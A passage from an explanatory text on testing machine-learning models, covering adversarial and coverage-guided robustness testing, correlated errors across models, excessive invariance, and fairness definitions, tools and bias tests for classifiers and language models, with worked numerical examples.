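Moving each pixel in the direction that raises the loss is much more effective than choosing directions at random. Suppose that changing any one pixel by 0.01 raises or lowers the loss by 0.005. If the tester picks random directions for 784 pixels, the effects mostly cancel and the total is typically about $0.005\times\sqrt{784}=0.14$. If every pixel moves in the harmful direction, the effects add up to $0.005\times784=3.92$, which is 28 times as much, even though both changed images are equally far from the seed.

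Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a stronger version. It starts from a small random change to the input and takes repeated gradient steps, keeping the total change within the bound, until the network's answer changes or time runs out. Both methods need access to the network's weights, which an outside tester of a commercial model usually lacks.

Coverage-guided search borrows an idea from ordinary software testing, where testers record which lines of code their tests have run and write new tests for the rest. A neural network runs much the same code on every input, so Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed counting neurons instead. A neuron is a small unit that combines numbers from the previous layer and passes on a result. Neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold $t$ on at least one test:

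$$NC(T,t)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\exists x\in T,\ f(n,x)>t\}|}{|N|},$$

where $T$ is the set of tests, $N$ the set of neurons and $f(n,x)$ the output of neuron $n$ on input $x$. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compares the measure to statement coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests have run.

A fuzzer is a program that makes many altered copies of its inputs. A coverage-guided fuzzer brightens, blurs or rotates a seed input, runs the network on the altered copy, and keeps the copy for further changes if it raises coverage. The robustness oracle then checks the copies for changed answers. *DeepHunter* (2018) reports large gains in coverage from this method. Even for neuron values outside the range seen in training, coverage of one network rose from 0.7% to 10.3%. Sun and colleagues' concolic testing is slower but more thorough. It alternates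 between running the network and calculating which small change to the input would activate a neuron that no test has activated yet. It covered about 96% to 98% of the neurons in an MNIST network, while DeepXplore covered 81% to 83% but finished in seconds.

But high coverage does not mean that the tests have found most of the failures. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, reached 100% neuron coverage of LeNet-1, a small network for reading digits, with just two inputs, and went on to find more failures. Pei and colleagues had reported only 57.7% for a network of the same design on all 10,000 MNIST test images. The gap probably comes mostly from the threshold, which Sekhon set at 0 and Pei and colleagues at 0.75 after rescaling the outputs. Because coverage can depend this much on one setting, a high figure is a weak reason to stop testing.

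Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated an earlier comparison of coverage-guided and gradient-guided search, this time on four datasets and nine networks. Gradient-guided search again found more failures. They also retrained networks on tests that raised coverage and on tests that did not, and found no significant difference in the quality of the retrained networks. This is fairly strong evidence that coverage adds little as a guide, at least for image classifiers of this size.

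Coverage-guided search does find different failures from gradient-based search, though. Yang and colleagues found that retraining on the failures from either method did not repair those from the other. Gradient-based retraining still did not repair the coverage-guided failures when the team limited the coverage-guided tool to adjusting pixel values, as the gradient methods do. The difference therefore does not come only from the blurring and rotation that coverage-guided tools also use.

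### Disagreement between models

Pei and colleagues built DeepXplore to avoid both labels and the limit to tiny changes. It takes several networks trained for the same task and a seed that they all put in the same class $c$. It picks one network $F_j$ at random and changes the seed so that this network becomes less confident in $c$ while the others stay confident. The search also tries to activate a neuron $n$ that no earlier test has activated. The quantity it maximises is

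$$\sum_{k\ne j}F_k(x)[c]-\lambda_1F_j(x)[c]+\lambda_2f_n(x),$$

where $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$, $f_n(x)$ is the output of the chosen neuron, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each aim. After each step, DeepXplore checks whether the networks still agree. If they don't, it saves the image as a test.

Pei and colleagues restricted the changes to keep the images realistic. For example, DeepXplore could lighten or darken the whole picture, cover part of it with a rectangle, or add small black patches like dirt on a lens. In one case, a driving network correctly steered left on a photograph of a bend, but steered right, towards the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

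Pei and colleagues tested fifteen networks, three for each of five datasets, with 2,000 seeds per network. For each of the three ImageNet networks, between 1,969 and 1,996 searches ended in a disagreement. For the digit networks the range was 827 to 1,968, although all three scored above 98% on the held-out set. DeepXplore searches for changes that cause disagreements, so these counts don't show how often the networks fail in ordinary use. Pei and colleagues also warn that the count is a poor measure of test quality, since slight variations on one image can produce many disagreements with the same cause. In one run with digits, giving weight to neuron coverage reduced the disagreements from 871 to 776 but made the images more varied.

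A disagreement between networks doesn't show which one is wrong, so Pei and colleagues labelled inputs for retraining by majority vote. They acknowledged that all the networks might make the same mistake but thought it unlikely, because developers usually build and train their networks independently.

Sekhon disputes this because the same experts may have built all the available networks, with the same methods and errors. In Sekhon's tests, the oracle passed some wrong answers because every network gave them, and it also flagged some correct answers as failures.

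Later research on language models supports the objection. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

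Comparing two models' answers misses errors on questions where both choose the same wrong option. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of questions. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of questions and choose the same wrong option on about 0.3%, so the comparison misses only about 3% of the first model's errors. If instead both are wrong on 6% of questions and choose the same wrong option on 60% of those, they share a wrong answer on 3.6% of questions. The comparison then misses 36% of the first model's errors.

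Comparing more models helps detect errors but does not necessarily show which model is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so all 15 could have agreed on a wrong answer on at most 1.6%. Yet a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. A tester who flags any disagreement would therefore miss few questions on which some model is wrong, but using the majority's answer as the label would often give the wrong label.

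Choosing models from different families may not help much either. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined 15 small models that estimated unknown quantities. The models' average errors on each question correlated with one another at 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures less sensitive to extreme values. Errors were not clearly more alike within a family than across families.

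Shared errors also affect tests in which one language model marks another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that these judge models overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they accept mistakes they would have made too. They underrate more accurate models, because they mark a correct answer wrong whenever they would have answered incorrectly.

### When the answer should change

A network that gives the same answer to every input passes every robustness test. More realistically, a network may ignore a small change that does alter the right answer. Tramèr and colleagues call this excessive invariance. In the notation used here, with $c(x)$ for the true answer, the failing input $x^*$ meets three conditions:

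$$h(x^*)=h(x),\qquad c(x^*)\ne c(x),\qquad \|x^*-x\|\le b.$$

They also require that $x^*$ still belongs to some class, so a digit must become another digit and not a scribble. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a 3 into a 5, but an overly invariant network still classifies it as a 3. The robustness oracle passes this wrong prediction and reports a violation if another network correctly classifies the image as a 5.

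To make such images automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took a digit, found the most similar image of a different digit, shifted and rotated it to line up with the first, and copied over some of the differences. They also edited 50 images by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of changed and unchanged digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a new label. With $L_\infty$ changes of up to 0.4, 37% of the automatic images and 88% of the handmade ones succeeded.

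The network tested on these images had a mathematical guarantee. Its developers had proved that, for 87% of the MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 could move the network away from the correct original label. On 100 automatically generated images, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it agreed with people only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the answer would stay the same even where people thought it should change.

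On images that people had relabelled after changes to a few pixels, a network with no special training for robustness agreed with people 80% of the time, while five robust networks agreed between 27% and 58% of the time. Agreement was lower for networks trained against larger changes.

No single bound $b$ suits every image. Let $\varepsilon^*(x)$ be the size of the smallest change that gives $x$ a different true answer. If $b$ is larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, the oracle counts a wrong answer as correct for some follow-ups, and if it is smaller, the test leaves out some larger changes that should not affect the answer. A distance that always matched people's judgement would solve this, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one is as hard as the classification task itself, because a program could use it to classify any image by finding the nearest labelled example.

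These experiments used MNIST because, in 2020, it was the only image task on which networks could withstand fairly large changes. The mismatch between pixel distance and meaning also affects photographs, as the goldfinch shows. Testing for excessive invariance requires changes that alter the right answer, and making them usually takes human judgement. Tramèr and colleagues point to similar work on text, in which people changed the meaning of documents by editing them as little as possible.

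### Retraining on the failures

Developers usually repair a neural network by adding the failing inputs to its training data, each with the label of the seed input it came from, and training again, because there is no faulty line of code to correct. Wang, Chen and colleagues built a testing tool around this step in *RobOT* (2021). The tool searches for failures, retrains the network on them, measures its robustness and repeats until the network meets a target. They measured robustness as accuracy on adversarial examples made with FGSM and PGD.

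RobOT chooses its tests by their loss, on the reasoning that an input with a high loss has more to teach the network. Since some seeds give high losses more easily than others, Wang and colleagues also measure how close a test is to the worst case near its own seed:

$$\mathrm{FOL}(x')=b\,\|\nabla_x\mathcal{L}(h(x'),y)\|_2.$$

When this value is near zero, no further small change would raise the loss much. The tool combines tests with low values and tests with high values so that the network trains on both strong and weak adversarial examples.

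Wang and colleagues gave RobOT and the coverage-guided tool ADAPT 20 minutes each to generate tests on four image datasets. RobOT found fewer failures, about 13,700 on average against ADAPT's 17,900, but retraining on them helped more, with average robustness figures of 51.1% for RobOT and 34.2% for ADAPT. When used to choose among existing tests, RobOT's measure also gave about 50% more improvement than DeepGini, which ranks tests by uncertainty.

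In a related experiment, retraining on adversarial examples slightly lowered held-out accuracy, from 99.02% to 98.95% on MNIST and from 90.39% to 90.13% on CIFAR-10. The largest drop was 1.7 points, on a set of house numbers. A developer looking only at held-out accuracy would have concluded that retraining made the network slightly worse.

The improvement did not fully carry over to other kinds of failure. Networks retrained on FGSM and PGD examples did noticeably worse on tests from DeepXplore, ADAPT and a third tool, and on CIFAR-10 the best retrained network classified only about a quarter of the DeepXplore tests correctly. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that retraining on either search method's tests does not repair all the failures the other finds. A later version of the tool, QuoTe, applies the same approach to fairness as well as robustness.

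### Later work and language models

More recent work has looked for better ways to judge whether a set of tests is varied enough. In *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025) used coverage-guided fuzzing to turn images of digits, house numbers and traffic signs into corner cases, which they define as images that a network is likely to misclassify. Because of this definition, image classifiers' low scores on the corner cases don't estimate their error rate in use.

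They then measured how far the network's internal representation of each test image lay from the average for its class. To check whether a greater distance indicates a better test set, they made 129 faulty versions of the networks by planting faults in their training. The measure correlated at 0.87 with how well a test set exposed the faults, against 0.25 for an older measure that compares each test with its nearest training examples. The result suggests that a test's position in the network's internal representation may be a better guide to its usefulness than the number of neurons it activates, although planted faults in small classifiers are limited evidence about the large vision models of 2026.

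With a language model, the tester also has to allow for answers that vary by chance. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, and rewording them changes 70 of the answers. If repeating the original questions changes 40 answers, then rewording accounts for only about 30 of the 70. The standard error of that difference is about 10, so the effect is probably real, but less than half the size of the raw count.

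Paraphrases also cannot expose a model that ignores an important word. A model might answer Sydney however the tester asks for the capital of Australia, and so pass every time. The tester can catch this by also asking for Australia's largest city. The largest city is Sydney and the capital is Canberra, so a model that gives the same answer to both questions must be wrong about at least one.

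## What counts as a fairness failure, and how is it tested?

A robustness test changes something that should not affect the answer, such as the weather in a photograph of a road. A tester can check fairness in much the same way by changing a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age that should not affect the decision. But people also call a model unfair when whole groups get different results from it. *Fairness Testing* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 100 papers, therefore divides the usual definitions into individual fairness, which compares similar people, and group fairness, which compares results between groups. A model that passes a test for either kind can still fail a test for the other.

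### Comparing pairs of people

The simplest test on a pair takes one person's record, changes only the protected attribute and runs the model again. Testers call a changed decision a flip. If $a$ is the person's value of the protected attribute and $x$ is the rest of the record, the model passes when

$$h(x,a')=h(x,a)\quad\text{for every other value }a'.$$

This flip test is a metamorphic relation. *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017), which predates the survey with the same main title, points out that the tester needs no other oracle because the two outputs only have to match. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* (Ma, Tian and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from US census data. Two records agree in 13 entries and differ only in sex, yet the model puts the man and the woman in different income classes.

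Changing one entry may be too narrow a comparison. Suppose a hiring model prefers people with no gaps in their employment, and women in the data have more gaps because they took more parental leave. If the tester changes "female" to "male" but leaves the gap in place, the test doesn't show how the model would have treated the same applicant as a man. Counterfactual fairness also changes the features that the protected attribute causes:

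$$\Pr[h(x',a')=y\mid x,a]=\Pr[h(x,a)=y\mid x,a]\quad\text{for every decision }y.$$

Here $x'$ is the record this person would have had with the value $a'$. The definition uses probabilities because nobody can know that record exactly. To estimate the record, the tester needs a causal model of how sex affects employment history, and Chen and colleagues warn that the knowledge needed to build one can be hard to get. Two testers with different causal models may reach different verdicts on the same applicant.

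Fairness through awareness is a more general rule, for people who are similar but not identical. The tester chooses a distance $d$ between people and a distance $D$ between outputs, and requires for any two people $u$ and $v$ that

$$D(h(u),h(v))\le d(u,v).$$

For a loan, the distance $d$ might depend on income and savings but not on race. As with pixel distances in robustness tests, the test result depends heavily on the choice of distance.

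### Comparing groups

Group rules compare rates. Let $h=1$ mean that a lender's model approves a loan, let $Y=1$ mean that the applicant is in fact creditworthy, and let $A$ be the applicant's group. Statistical parity requires equal approval rates:

$$\Pr[h=1\mid A=a]=\Pr[h=1\mid A=b].$$

Equal opportunity requires equal approval rates among creditworthy applicants only:

$$\Pr[h=1\mid Y=1,A=a]=\Pr[h=1\mid Y=1,A=b].$$

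Equalized odds adds the same requirement for applicants who are not creditworthy:

$$\Pr[h=1\mid Y=0,A=a]=\Pr[h=1\mid Y=0,A=b].$$

A tester can check statistical parity on unlabelled applications if the applications record each person's group. Equal opportunity and equalized odds also need labels, which are hard to get for loans because a lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid.

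### Why the group rules conflict

Suppose 60 of 100 people in group A are creditworthy, but only 30 of 100 in group B. A perfect predictor approves exactly those 90 people for loans. It makes no mistakes in either group, so it meets equalized odds. But it approves 60% of group A and 30% of group B, so it misses statistical parity by 30 percentage points. The lender can close that gap only by rejecting creditworthy people or approving people who aren't creditworthy. The table shows what happens if the lender closes the gap while still lending to creditworthy people first.

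| How the lender decides | Approved in A and B | Share of creditworthy approved in A and B | Share of others approved in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect prediction | 60 and 30 | 100% and 100% | 0% and 0% |
| 45 loans to each group | 45 and 45 | 75% and 100% | 0% and 21% |
| 60 loans to each group | 60 and 60 | 100% and 100% | 0% and 43% |

With 60 loans to each group, the lender meets statistical parity and equal opportunity together, but only by lending to 30 people in group B who are not creditworthy. No useful model can meet both parity and equalized odds in this example. To see why, suppose a model does meet equalized odds, so that in both groups it approves a share $t$ of creditworthy applicants and a share $f$ of the others. If $b_A$ and $b_B$ are the shares of creditworthy people in the two groups, the approval rate in group A is $tb_A+f(1-b_A)$, with the same expression for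 B, and the gap between them is

$$(t-f)(b_A-b_B).$$

The gap is zero only if the groups have equal shares of creditworthy people or if $t=f$. But a model with $t=f$ approves creditworthy and uncreditworthy people at the same rate, so its decisions are no better than random.

A similar conflict concerns what an approval means. Suppose $t$ is 80% and $f$ is 20% in both groups. The model approves 48 creditworthy people and 8 others in group A, so 86% of its approvals are sound. In group B it approves 24 creditworthy people and 14 others, so only 63% are. In general, the share of sound approvals in a group with a creditworthy share $b$ is

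$$\frac{tb}{tb+f(1-b)}.$$

When $b$ differs between the groups, a model that has equal error rates and approves some creditworthy applicants can have equal shares of sound approvals only if $f=0$, meaning that it never approves an uncreditworthy applicant.

Galhotra and colleagues cite an investigation of COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, which found that the program wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. That gap violates equalized odds. But if recorded reoffending rates differ between the groups, an imperfect program whose "high risk" label is equally reliable for both will generally have unequal error rates. The gap therefore doesn't show whether the label is equally reliable for both groups, and neither the error rates nor the label's reliability shows whether the records are fair.

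A tester has to choose a definition before testing. When the groups have different shares of creditworthy people, a useful model will always violate at least one of the definitions, so testing them all and finding a violation would reveal nothing about the model. Equal opportunity suits a case where wrongly refusing someone is the main harm, and equalized odds suits one where wrong approvals matter as well. Both rely on the labels, so if a label records whether a past loan officer approved the applicant, a model that perfectly copies the officer's prejudiced decisions will meet equalized odds. Statistical parity avoids this problem because it ignores the labels, but it also ignores real differences in ability to repay.

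Rules for groups can conflict with the flip test too. To approve 45 people in each group, the lender needs a stricter cut-off for group A than for group B. Anyone whose score falls between the two cut-offs would get a different decision as a member of the other group, so the model fails the flip test.

### A model that never looks at race

Removing a protected attribute such as race from a model's inputs ensures that the model passes the flip test, because changing the attribute can no longer change the decision. But the model may still use a proxy, another feature that carries much of the same information.

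Suppose a town has two postcodes, north and south. Group A has 80 people in the north and 20 in the south, and group B has 20 in the north and 80 in the south. A model that approves everyone in the north and nobody in the south passes the flip test for all 200 people, yet it approves 80% of group A and 20% of group B.

Galhotra and colleagues report that in 2016 Amazon's software chose which areas would get free same-day delivery without explicitly considering race, but often left out minority neighbourhoods even when it included every neighbourhood around them.

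Statistical parity detects the postcode model, but a gap in outcomes alone doesn't show whether postcode is a proxy for race or is legitimately related to repayment. Counterfactual fairness could also detect it if the tester's causal model includes an effect of race on where people live. The follow-up input would then change both race and postcode, and some decisions would change.

### How Themis measures discrimination

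Galhotra and colleagues built a tool called Themis to estimate how often a model fails the flip test. The user supplies the program, a list of the values each input can take, a confidence level and an acceptable margin of error. Themis then does the following:

1. It makes up a person by choosing a random value for every input, and runs the program.
2. It runs the program again on versions of that person with every other value of the protected attribute, stopping as soon as the decision changes.
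3. It repeats this with new random people and keeps track of $p$, the share of the $r$ people so far whose decision changed.
4. After a minimum number of people, it stops once $z\sqrt{p(1-p)/r}$ is below the acceptable margin, where $z$ depends on the confidence level.

At 99% confidence, $z$ is about 2.58. If 11% of decisions flip, Themis needs to test about 260 people for a margin of five percentage points and about 6,500 for a margin of one. The formula fails when no decisions flip, because $p=0$ gives a margin of zero even if Themis has tested only a few people. The rule of three gives a better upper limit on the flip rate in that case.

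Themis can also estimate the gap in approval rates. It generates random people for each value of the protected attribute, then subtracts the lowest approval rate from the highest.

Galhotra and colleagues tested 20 versions of eight decision programs, trained on census records or German credit records. The developers of 12 versions had tried to prevent discrimination. One of these was a decision tree designed not to discriminate by gender, and its approval rates for men and women differed by only 0.52 percentage points. But changing gender alone changed its decision for 11.27% of the made-up people in the test. These figures can both be right if changes in opposite directions nearly cancel, with about 5.9% of people doing better as one gender and about 5.4% as the other.

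The same tree changed its decision for 38.4% of people when Themis altered race, which the tree's developers had not set out to protect. When Themis could alter gender, race and marital status together, the figure rose to 77.2%. For another program, altering race and country of birth changed 98.1% of decisions. These last figures sound worse than they are, because a person counts if any one of the altered versions gets a different decision. With dozens of countries to try, a program can score very high even if only a few of them change its decisions.

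Galhotra and colleagues prove that the gap between groups can never exceed the share of flips in a population that contains every possible combination of inputs equally often. The postcode model can have a gap of 60 points and no flips because race and postcode are related in the real population. If Themis tested this model on randomly generated people, it would find almost no gap, because their race and postcode would be unrelated. To detect a proxy, the tester has to supply records from the real population, which Themis also allows.

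### Searching for discriminatory pairs

Random sampling works well for estimating how often a model fails, but it is slow at collecting examples of failures, which developers want for retraining. Udeshi, Arora and Chattopadhyay (2018), in *Automated Directed Fairness Testing*, built Aequitas, which starts with random sampling and then searches around each failure it finds. They reason that if a model treats similar inputs similarly, and it fails the flip test for one person, it will probably fail for people who closely resemble them too.

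If 1% of possible inputs fail, testing about 300 random inputs gives a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Aequitas then changes the unprotected entries of each failing record by one unit at a time and repeats the flip test. It can choose these changes in three ways. The simplest picks both the entry and the direction at random. The second is more likely to pick the direction that has produced more failures for that entry. The third is also more likely to pick the entries that have produced the most failures.

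In tests on six classifiers, up to 70% of the inputs Aequitas generated were failures. Adding them to the training data reduced the share of failing inputs by up to 94%.

*Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) replaces most of this trial and error with gradients. Its tool, ADF, starts with a real record and finds the version with a different protected attribute whose output differs most from the original. It then tries to move the two records to opposite sides of the model's decision boundary. An ordinary adversarial attack might push both across together, so ADF calculates the gradient for each record and changes only the entries whose gradients have the same sign in both. It makes the same changes to both records, so they still differ only in the protected attribute. ADF repeats this up to ten times.

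Once it has a failing pair, ADF switches to changes that hardly affect the output, so that the two records stay on opposite sides of the boundary. It favours the entries with the smallest gradients and chooses the direction of each change at random.

Zhang and colleagues follow one man's census record through both stages of ADF. The original record passed the flip test. ADF then changed five entries, including his weekly hours from 40 to 41, and the new record failed. In the second stage, weekly hours had the smallest gradients and a 61% chance of being selected. ADF changed them back to 40, which produced a second failing record.

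The comparison of ADF and Aequitas covered six combinations of dataset and protected attribute. Each tool made 1,000 attempts in the first stage (600 on the small credit dataset) and another 1,000 around each failure found in that stage. On average, 40.9% of the distinct records ADF generated failed the flip test, against 18.2% for Aequitas. For gender in the census data, ADF found 47,644 failures among 259,227 records, while Aequitas found 2,930 among 32,148. One reason for the difference is that Aequitas learns a single set of sampling probabilities for all records, so it often generates the same record twice.

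Like DeepXplore's counts of disagreements, these percentages don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use. Thousands of failures may come from slight variations of one person's data.

### Are the generated people realistic?

None of these tools checks whether a generated person could exist. In the census example, one of ADF's five changes replaced the man's native country entry of 100, a code for "missing", with 39, the highest valid country code. This gave him a country of birth only because of how the dataset numbers its entries.

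In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) object that such records may misrepresent a model's fairness because no real applicant will ever match them, and give the example of a ten-year-old who gets a loan. Their tool of the same name uses a generator, a second neural network that has learned to turn lists of random numbers into records resembling the real ones.

The tool generates a million records and asks the model under test to classify them. It then fits a flat boundary between the lists of numbers that lead to approval and those that lead to refusal. If $z$ is one such list, $w$ a unit vector at right angles to the boundary and $b$ a constant, the tool moves $z$ straight to the boundary in one step:

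$$z_0=z-(w^{\top}z+b)\,w.$$

The real boundary is probably curved, so the tool also tries a point slightly to either side. It turns all three points into records and applies the flip test to each until one fails. Failures are more likely near the boundary because a small change there can alter the decision. The tool needs only the model's outputs, while ADF needs its weights.

Xiao and colleagues scored realism by comparing the spread of values in each column, and the relationships between columns, with the real data, where 100% is a perfect match. Latent Imitator scored 80% to 83%, ADF 64% to 74% and Aequitas 46% to 69%. Latent Imitator's records therefore look more like the real population as a whole, although a good average doesn't guarantee that each record describes a plausible person.

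A simpler answer to the objection is to start with real people. Xiao and colleagues also applied the flip test to the original records and to random ones:

| Data and protected attribute | Random records that failed | Real records that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 7.1% | 16.3% |
| Census, age | 10.7% | 26.9% |
| German credit, gender | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| German credit, age | 42.0% | 42.2% |
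| Bank marketing, age | 25.8% | 27.9% |
| Medical spending, gender | 7.8% | 11.7% |

In every row, failures were more common among the real records. This is good evidence that the failures don't come only from records describing impossible people, and that random sampling can make a model look fairer than it is. The credit network classified every record correctly, probably by memorising its 600 examples, yet 42% of its decisions depended on age.

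Changing a protected attribute in a real record can make the record unrealistic. If the tester changes a married man's sex but leaves "husband" unchanged, the new record describes a female husband. Xiao and colleagues found only weak correlations between protected attributes and other columns, averaging between 0.05 and 0.10, but an average over many columns can be low even when one correlation, such as that between sex and "husband", is strong.

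After the model was retrained on the failures that Latent Imitator found, changing only a person's race flipped the prediction for 8.6% of real census records, down from 16.3%. Accuracy fell from 88.2% to 87.0%. The gap between racial groups in the rate of favourable predictions fell only from 0.09 to 0.08, so a developer who fixes failures on pairs of records that differ only in race still needs a separate test for gaps between groups.

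### Where the pass mark comes from

For a single pair of inputs and a yes-or-no decision, the flip test needs no threshold, because the two decisions either match or don't. Most other tests do need one, and neither Aequitas nor Themis can determine the right value. Users of Aequitas choose how far two outputs may differ, and users of Themis choose the share of flips or the gap between groups that counts as discrimination.

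The best-known number comes from US hiring. Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rule of thumb for spotting selection procedures that might disadvantage a group. A procedure falls short if the selection rate for one race, sex or ethnic group is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group:

$$\frac{\text{lowest selection rate}}{\text{highest selection rate}}<0.8.$$

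An employer that hires 50% of applicants from one group and 35% from another has a ratio of 0.7, which is below the four-fifths threshold. Under the guidelines, this counts as evidence of adverse impact, not proof of illegal discrimination, and the employer can defend the procedure by showing that it is job-related.

A ratio doesn't account for sample size. If an employer hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but the gap could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 applicants in each group, hiring rates of 50% and 42% pass with a ratio of 0.84, though chance would almost never produce that gap. The guidelines let agencies consider statistical significance in both situations, but a program that checks only the ratio does not.

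The result also depends on which outcome the tester counts. Approval rates of 95% and 80% have a ratio of 0.84, so they pass. But the refusal rates are 5% and 20%, so people in one group are four times as likely to be refused.

The four-fifths rule is a looser form of statistical parity, so it has the same weaknesses. The perfect lender, with approval rates of 60% and 30%, fails because its ratio of 0.5 is below the required 0.8. A model can pass if its flips in opposite directions cancel out.

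### What developers do in practice

Most of these methods come from universities, and software companies may not use them much. In *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, de Souza Santos, de Morais Leça and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 people at a large South American software company in 2024 who worked on four AI projects, including facial recognition and a program that translates sign language into Portuguese text.

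The teams mostly improvised their testing. They tried the system on people with different skin tones, and they altered images or generated synthetic ones to fill gaps in the data. They adjusted the model after each round. They often measured performance with accuracy, precision and recall (the share of true cases that a model finds), although one interviewee warned that accuracy can hide poor performance when the data are unbalanced.

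Data scientists and programmers did most of this work, with little involvement from professional testers. Interviewees described five obstacles: unrepresentative data, pressure to release quickly, a lack of suitable tools and metrics, teams with too little diversity or expertise, and models whose behaviour they could not explain. The company had no standard procedure, which is notable for a firm with 1,200 employees that worked on facial recognition, among other things, though one company can't represent the whole industry.

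### Fairness tests for language models

Text has no column for race or sex, so the tester must find the words that reveal them. Zhang and colleagues adapted ADF to networks that label online comments as toxic or not, using lists of words for countries, ethnic groups, races and religions. They took 1,000 Wikipedia comments that mentioned an ethnic group and replaced each ethnic group word with the alternatives from the list. One network changed its label for 117 of the comments and another for 52. Some of these changes may be false alarms, because a comment about the history of one people can become nonsense, or an insult, when it names another.

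Tests of large language models more often use questions with known answers. Boufaied, de Souza Santos and Barcomb (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on questions from a collection called BBQ. "Intersectional" here refers to combinations of protected attributes. For example, a model might treat women and men equally, and Black and white people equally, but still treat Black women worse.

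In one BBQ question, a Black man and then a white woman approach the narrator, and the model has to say which of them wanted to buy drugs. In the ambiguous version, the correct answer is that nobody can tell. The other version adds that the man was lost and the woman was looking for cannabis, so the correct answer is the woman. Boufaied and colleagues used 5,232 questions that combine race with gender and 2,880 that combine race with social class, half of them ambiguous.

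On the ambiguous questions about race and gender, five models correctly declined to choose at least 99% of the time, while the small model Llama-3-8B did so only 24% of the time. Race and class were harder, with 82% to 91% for the same five models and 46% for Llama. When the text did contain the answer, all six did better on race and class if that answer fitted a stereotype:

| Model | Accuracy when the answer fits a stereotype | Accuracy when it contradicts one |
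|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 72% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 76% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 80% | 67% |

With 1,440 questions, gaps of 10 to 18 points are unlikely to be due to chance, though many BBQ questions are variations on the same scene. For race and gender, Boufaied and colleagues report the opposite pattern in five of the six models. That result is doubtful because they report the same six numbers both as accuracies on counter-stereotype questions and as bias scores, so at least one of the two columns is probably wrong.

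They also measured how evenly the models gave favourable answers to people from different combined groups. One measure takes the gap between each group's rate of favourable answers and the overall rate, multiplies it by the group's share of the questions, and reports the largest result. No model scored above 0.03, but a low score can hide a large gap for a small group, much as overall accuracy can. A group with 5% of the questions could be 40 percentage points below the overall rate and score only 0.02.

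A second measure, differential fairness, compares the best-treated and worst-treated groups directly, whatever their size. It is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 1.11 on the unambiguous questions about race and class, so one group got some outcome about three times as often as another. Its drawback is that it becomes infinite if any group has a rate of zero, as happened for five of the six models on the unambiguous questions about race and gender. Boufaied and colleagues note that neither measure has an accepted threshold for calling a model unfair.

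If a model gives a stereotyped answer to a question 5% of the time, a single run will also probably miss it, but 20 runs have a 64% chance of catching it. Boufaied and colleagues asked 448 of the questions 20 times each, including 112 ambiguous questions with a negative slant, such as one asking who stole something. Llama gave a stereotyped answer at least once to all 112, Gemini 2.5 Flash to 12, GPT-4o to 5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to none.

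## Can a test check the reasons for an answer?

The flip test can show that race affected a decision, but detecting other bad reasons requires other tests. The network that relied on surgical ink could diagnose many skin lesions correctly, so it would pass a test that checked only its answers.

A tester can check a model's reasons with three different rules:

- The model should rely on a permitted part of the input, such as the lesion and not the ink around it.
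- The model should rely on the same part after a harmless change. If it uses the lesion's edge in one photograph, it should still use the edge in a slightly darker copy.
- An explanation of the answer should be faithful, meaning that it reports what the output in fact depended on.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. For example, a network that bases its diagnosis on the ink in every photograph would pass a test for using the same part each time, but fail a test for using a permitted part. An explanation that points to the ink is faithful because it identifies what the network used, even though ink is a bad reason for a diagnosis.

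### How attribution works

Testers usually use attribution to estimate which part of an input a network used. Attribution gives each part a score for how much it contributed to the output. For an image, the scores form a heatmap, also called a saliency map.

The simplest score is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the tester changed one part of the input slightly. It doesn't measure how much that part contributed to the output. For example, if a lender's score is $f=2a+b$ and an applicant has $a=1$ and $b=10$, the gradients are 2 for $a$ and 1 for $b$, so $a$ looks more important. Multiplying each gradient by the input's value gives 2 for $a$ and 10 for $b$, which ranks $b$ first. Both rankings are correct, because an extra unit of $a$ would raise the score more than an extra unit of $b$, but $b$ supplied 10 of the applicant's 12 points.

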